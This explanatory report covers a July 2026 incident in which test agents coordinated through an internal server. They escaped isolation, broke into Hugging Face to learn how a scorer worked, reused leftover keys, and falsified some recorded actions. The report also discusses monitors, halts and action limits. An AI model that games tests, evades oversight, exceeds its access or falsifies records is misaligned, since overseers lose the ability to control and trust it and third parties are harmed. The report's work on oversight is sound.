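Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The timeline draws on OpenAI's technical report on the incident and other published accounts.

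| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another on an internal server and used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Made the server crash through heavy use | Found the break-in, rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they knew of |
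| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it was affected |
| 19–21 July | Gained further control of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, found the link on 20 July and announced it on 21 July |

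OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents partly by accident. While investigating a 19 July alert about activity inside its own systems, it found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI along with Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Over the five days or so that the main message board was active, that is an average of one item every six or seven seconds. METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although it found them often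 unreliable.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

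METR understands that OpenAI had never set up the check the AI copies were trying to evade. Hundreds of copies therefore acted on the same wrong assumption, which a person could have corrected in one sentence. Having more copies review one another's work did not help, because they had all read the same published description of the test.

### Speed or numbers in the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It counted 7,677 on the busiest day, 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is an average of one about every 11 seconds for 24 hours, a pace no single human attacker could keep up.

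Divided among 700 agents, however, the total comes to about 11 actions each for the whole day. Some agents took far more actions than others, and the count leaves out the agents' reasoning and messages and whatever Hugging Face could not recover. Even so, the attack's overall pace came largely from the number of agents.

METR also found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. For example, some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test to gain information for the others. A long-running agent resembles a fast one in that both can take many steps in a row, so this is evidence that having many agents gave the group an advantage that serial speed could not. METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

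In OpenAI's account, serial speed could have played a larger part. It attributes the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face to one instance of the unreleased model, although other agents supplied credentials and techniques. The attack went from running code on a single machine to administrator access across several computer clusters in under 13 hours. Those steps depended on one another, so 700 agents could not simply have divided them up.

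The agents first ran code at Hugging Face on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and the last recovered action came about two days later, on Monday afternoon. At a third of the speed, they could still have gained administrator access before Hugging Face shut them out. At a tenth of the speed, they would have needed more than five days to gain it and would probably have run out of time. A faster attack would have gained the same access sooner and left more of the weekend to use it.

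OpenAI's delays were much longer. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in, and a security tool had raised an alert two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reaches a similar judgement. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, and staff looked into each one. OpenAI had people available, but those who saw the early alert did not recognise how serious it was.

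The table estimates what would have happened in each case if the machines had worked at a tenth of their actual speed and people had reacted as they did.

| Case | Time the machines took | What people did | At a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 2010 | 13 minutes from the first selling to the halt | Nobody stopped the program before the halt | Over two hours in which to stop it |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Stopped the orders after 45 minutes | About a tenth of the unwanted trades |
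| Hugging Face's network | Under 13 hours to administrator access | Cut off access after about two days | Probably no administrator access |
| OpenAI's warning signs | Over six weeks from the first sighting to the break-in | Let the tests continue | Probably little difference |

Speed therefore mattered in three of the four rows, while in OpenAI's case late recognition mattered most. Knight's speed was throughput, which more servers could have supplied. At Hugging Face, the pace of each instance cannot be separated from the help it got from hundreds of others. The 2010 crash is the clearest example of harm from a fast sequence of reactions.

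These cases are also poor evidence about the fastest instances, because OpenAI previewed Ultrafast in August 2026, a month after the intrusion. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. If that tendency depends on how much an agent has thought, a faster agent would do the same amount of thinking sooner and leave its supervisors less time to respond.

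### Defenders with fast AI

Defenders can use the same technology. Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reported that the company's system used a language model to separate worrying signals from routine activity. AI agents then reviewed the attackers' recorded actions and reconstructed the sequence of events within hours instead of days, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*.

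Elastic, which sells security software, reports that commercial AI services blocked Hugging Face's evidence because their safety filters recognised it as attack material. Hugging Face therefore had to run models of its own. Safeguards meant to slow attackers can also slow defenders, unless the defenders arrange access beforehand.

OpenAI uses Ultrafast to respond to incidents in its own systems. When an alert arrives, engineers have the model read logs, summarise conversations, suggest what to check next and help prepare a fix. The engineers still make the decisions and install the fix. OpenAI sells the service and offers only a description as evidence, with no figures for how much sooner its incidents end.

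Faster reading would have helped most at Knight, where 97 e-mails naming the error arrived over an hour and a half. Even a slow model checking them could have warned somebody before the market opened. At OpenAI, a model could have connected the incidents of May, June and July, because the evidence was already in its records. On 6 July, the company's incident response leaders did not know that the agents had been using the server as a message board, and they would not have learned this from a quicker repair.

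### Fixing the weakness

After finding a fault, organisations still have to write or obtain a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, and attackers need only one machine that they have missed.

OpenAI rebuilt its compromised server about five and a half hours after opening a security incident on 5 July. Less than two days later, the agents were back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had reported the earlier flaw to the software's developer on 6 July, but fixing it would not have protected against the new one.

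On 19 July, agents also exploited a publicly known flaw in Linux, the operating system on OpenAI's machines. They adapted a published method of attack to a machine that still had the flaw. Installing a known repair sooner could have stopped them, which supports Haigh's advice to fix known weaknesses within hours.

Knight's failure explains why companies hesitate to move that fast. It began when a software update missed one server, and a hurried correction spread the fault to seven more. Suppose an organisation needs one day to understand a flaw and two weeks to test and install the repair. An AI that cut the day to an hour would shorten the process by only about 6%. To gain much more, the organisation would have to automate testing and installation too, or take a system offline while it waits.

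### Halts and speed limits for AI

OpenAI has adopted something like the exchange's halt. It monitors its models' reasoning and actions and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. The most serious alerts trigger a call to staff at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

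OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If the whole response takes an hour, the agents could have reached Hugging Face about 24 times as fast and the team would still have had time to stop them. This assumes that the monitoring works as well on new behaviour as on behaviour OpenAI has already studied.

The rule limits clock time, so the amount of work done before a pause varies with the speed and number of instances. In an hour, one instance of GPT-5.6 Sol at 102 tokens a second writes about 370,000 tokens, and one on Ultrafast writes up to 2.7 million. Seven hundred instances at the ordinary speed write about 257 million.

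It is also unclear whether the rule would have stopped the test in June. Staff who investigated the alert on 27 June correctly explained it as the result of a test, then let the test continue. Staff could do the same again if they treat "it's only the test" as an all-clear. OpenAI is therefore also drawing up a list of behaviours that would require a set response, including unauthorised coordination between agents. That would be closer to the exchange's halt, which did not depend on anyone's explanation.

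OpenAI took longer to stop the agents than to decide to stop them. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the unreleased model's family, but found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. In a separate test on 19 July, agents had recovered keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access, so a halt has to cover what agents leave behind as well as the running copies. OpenAI is building tools that can stop tests across the company by type of task or agent.

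Agents may also tamper with the records that a halt relies on, which no trading program in these cases did. METR found that agents had falsified some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

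A check before each risky action avoids some of this delay. In one of OpenAI's products, a second model reviews actions that need special permission and either blocks them or asks the user. In OpenAI's early experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts tested. The reviewer runs at machine speed, so it could keep up with a fast agent, but the agents in those transcripts were not trying to get past it.

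Capping the tokens per second of each instance would give people more time to follow its work, but an operator could run more instances instead, and the attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on having many. Capping the number of instances would not slow down a single fast one. Limiting the total work that a group of instances may do before a person checks it would address both speed and numbers, much as Knight's $2 million limit would have applied to one fast server or ten slow ones.

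Choosing what to count is difficult. Dollars measured Knight's exposure directly, but a million tokens may contain a harmless essay or a break-in. Companies could instead count actions that matter more, such as using new credentials or connecting to outside systems, and require approval after a small number of them.

Rules alone would not guarantee that the limits work. When Knight failed, an SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders beyond pre-set limits. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate about its controls less than five months earlier.
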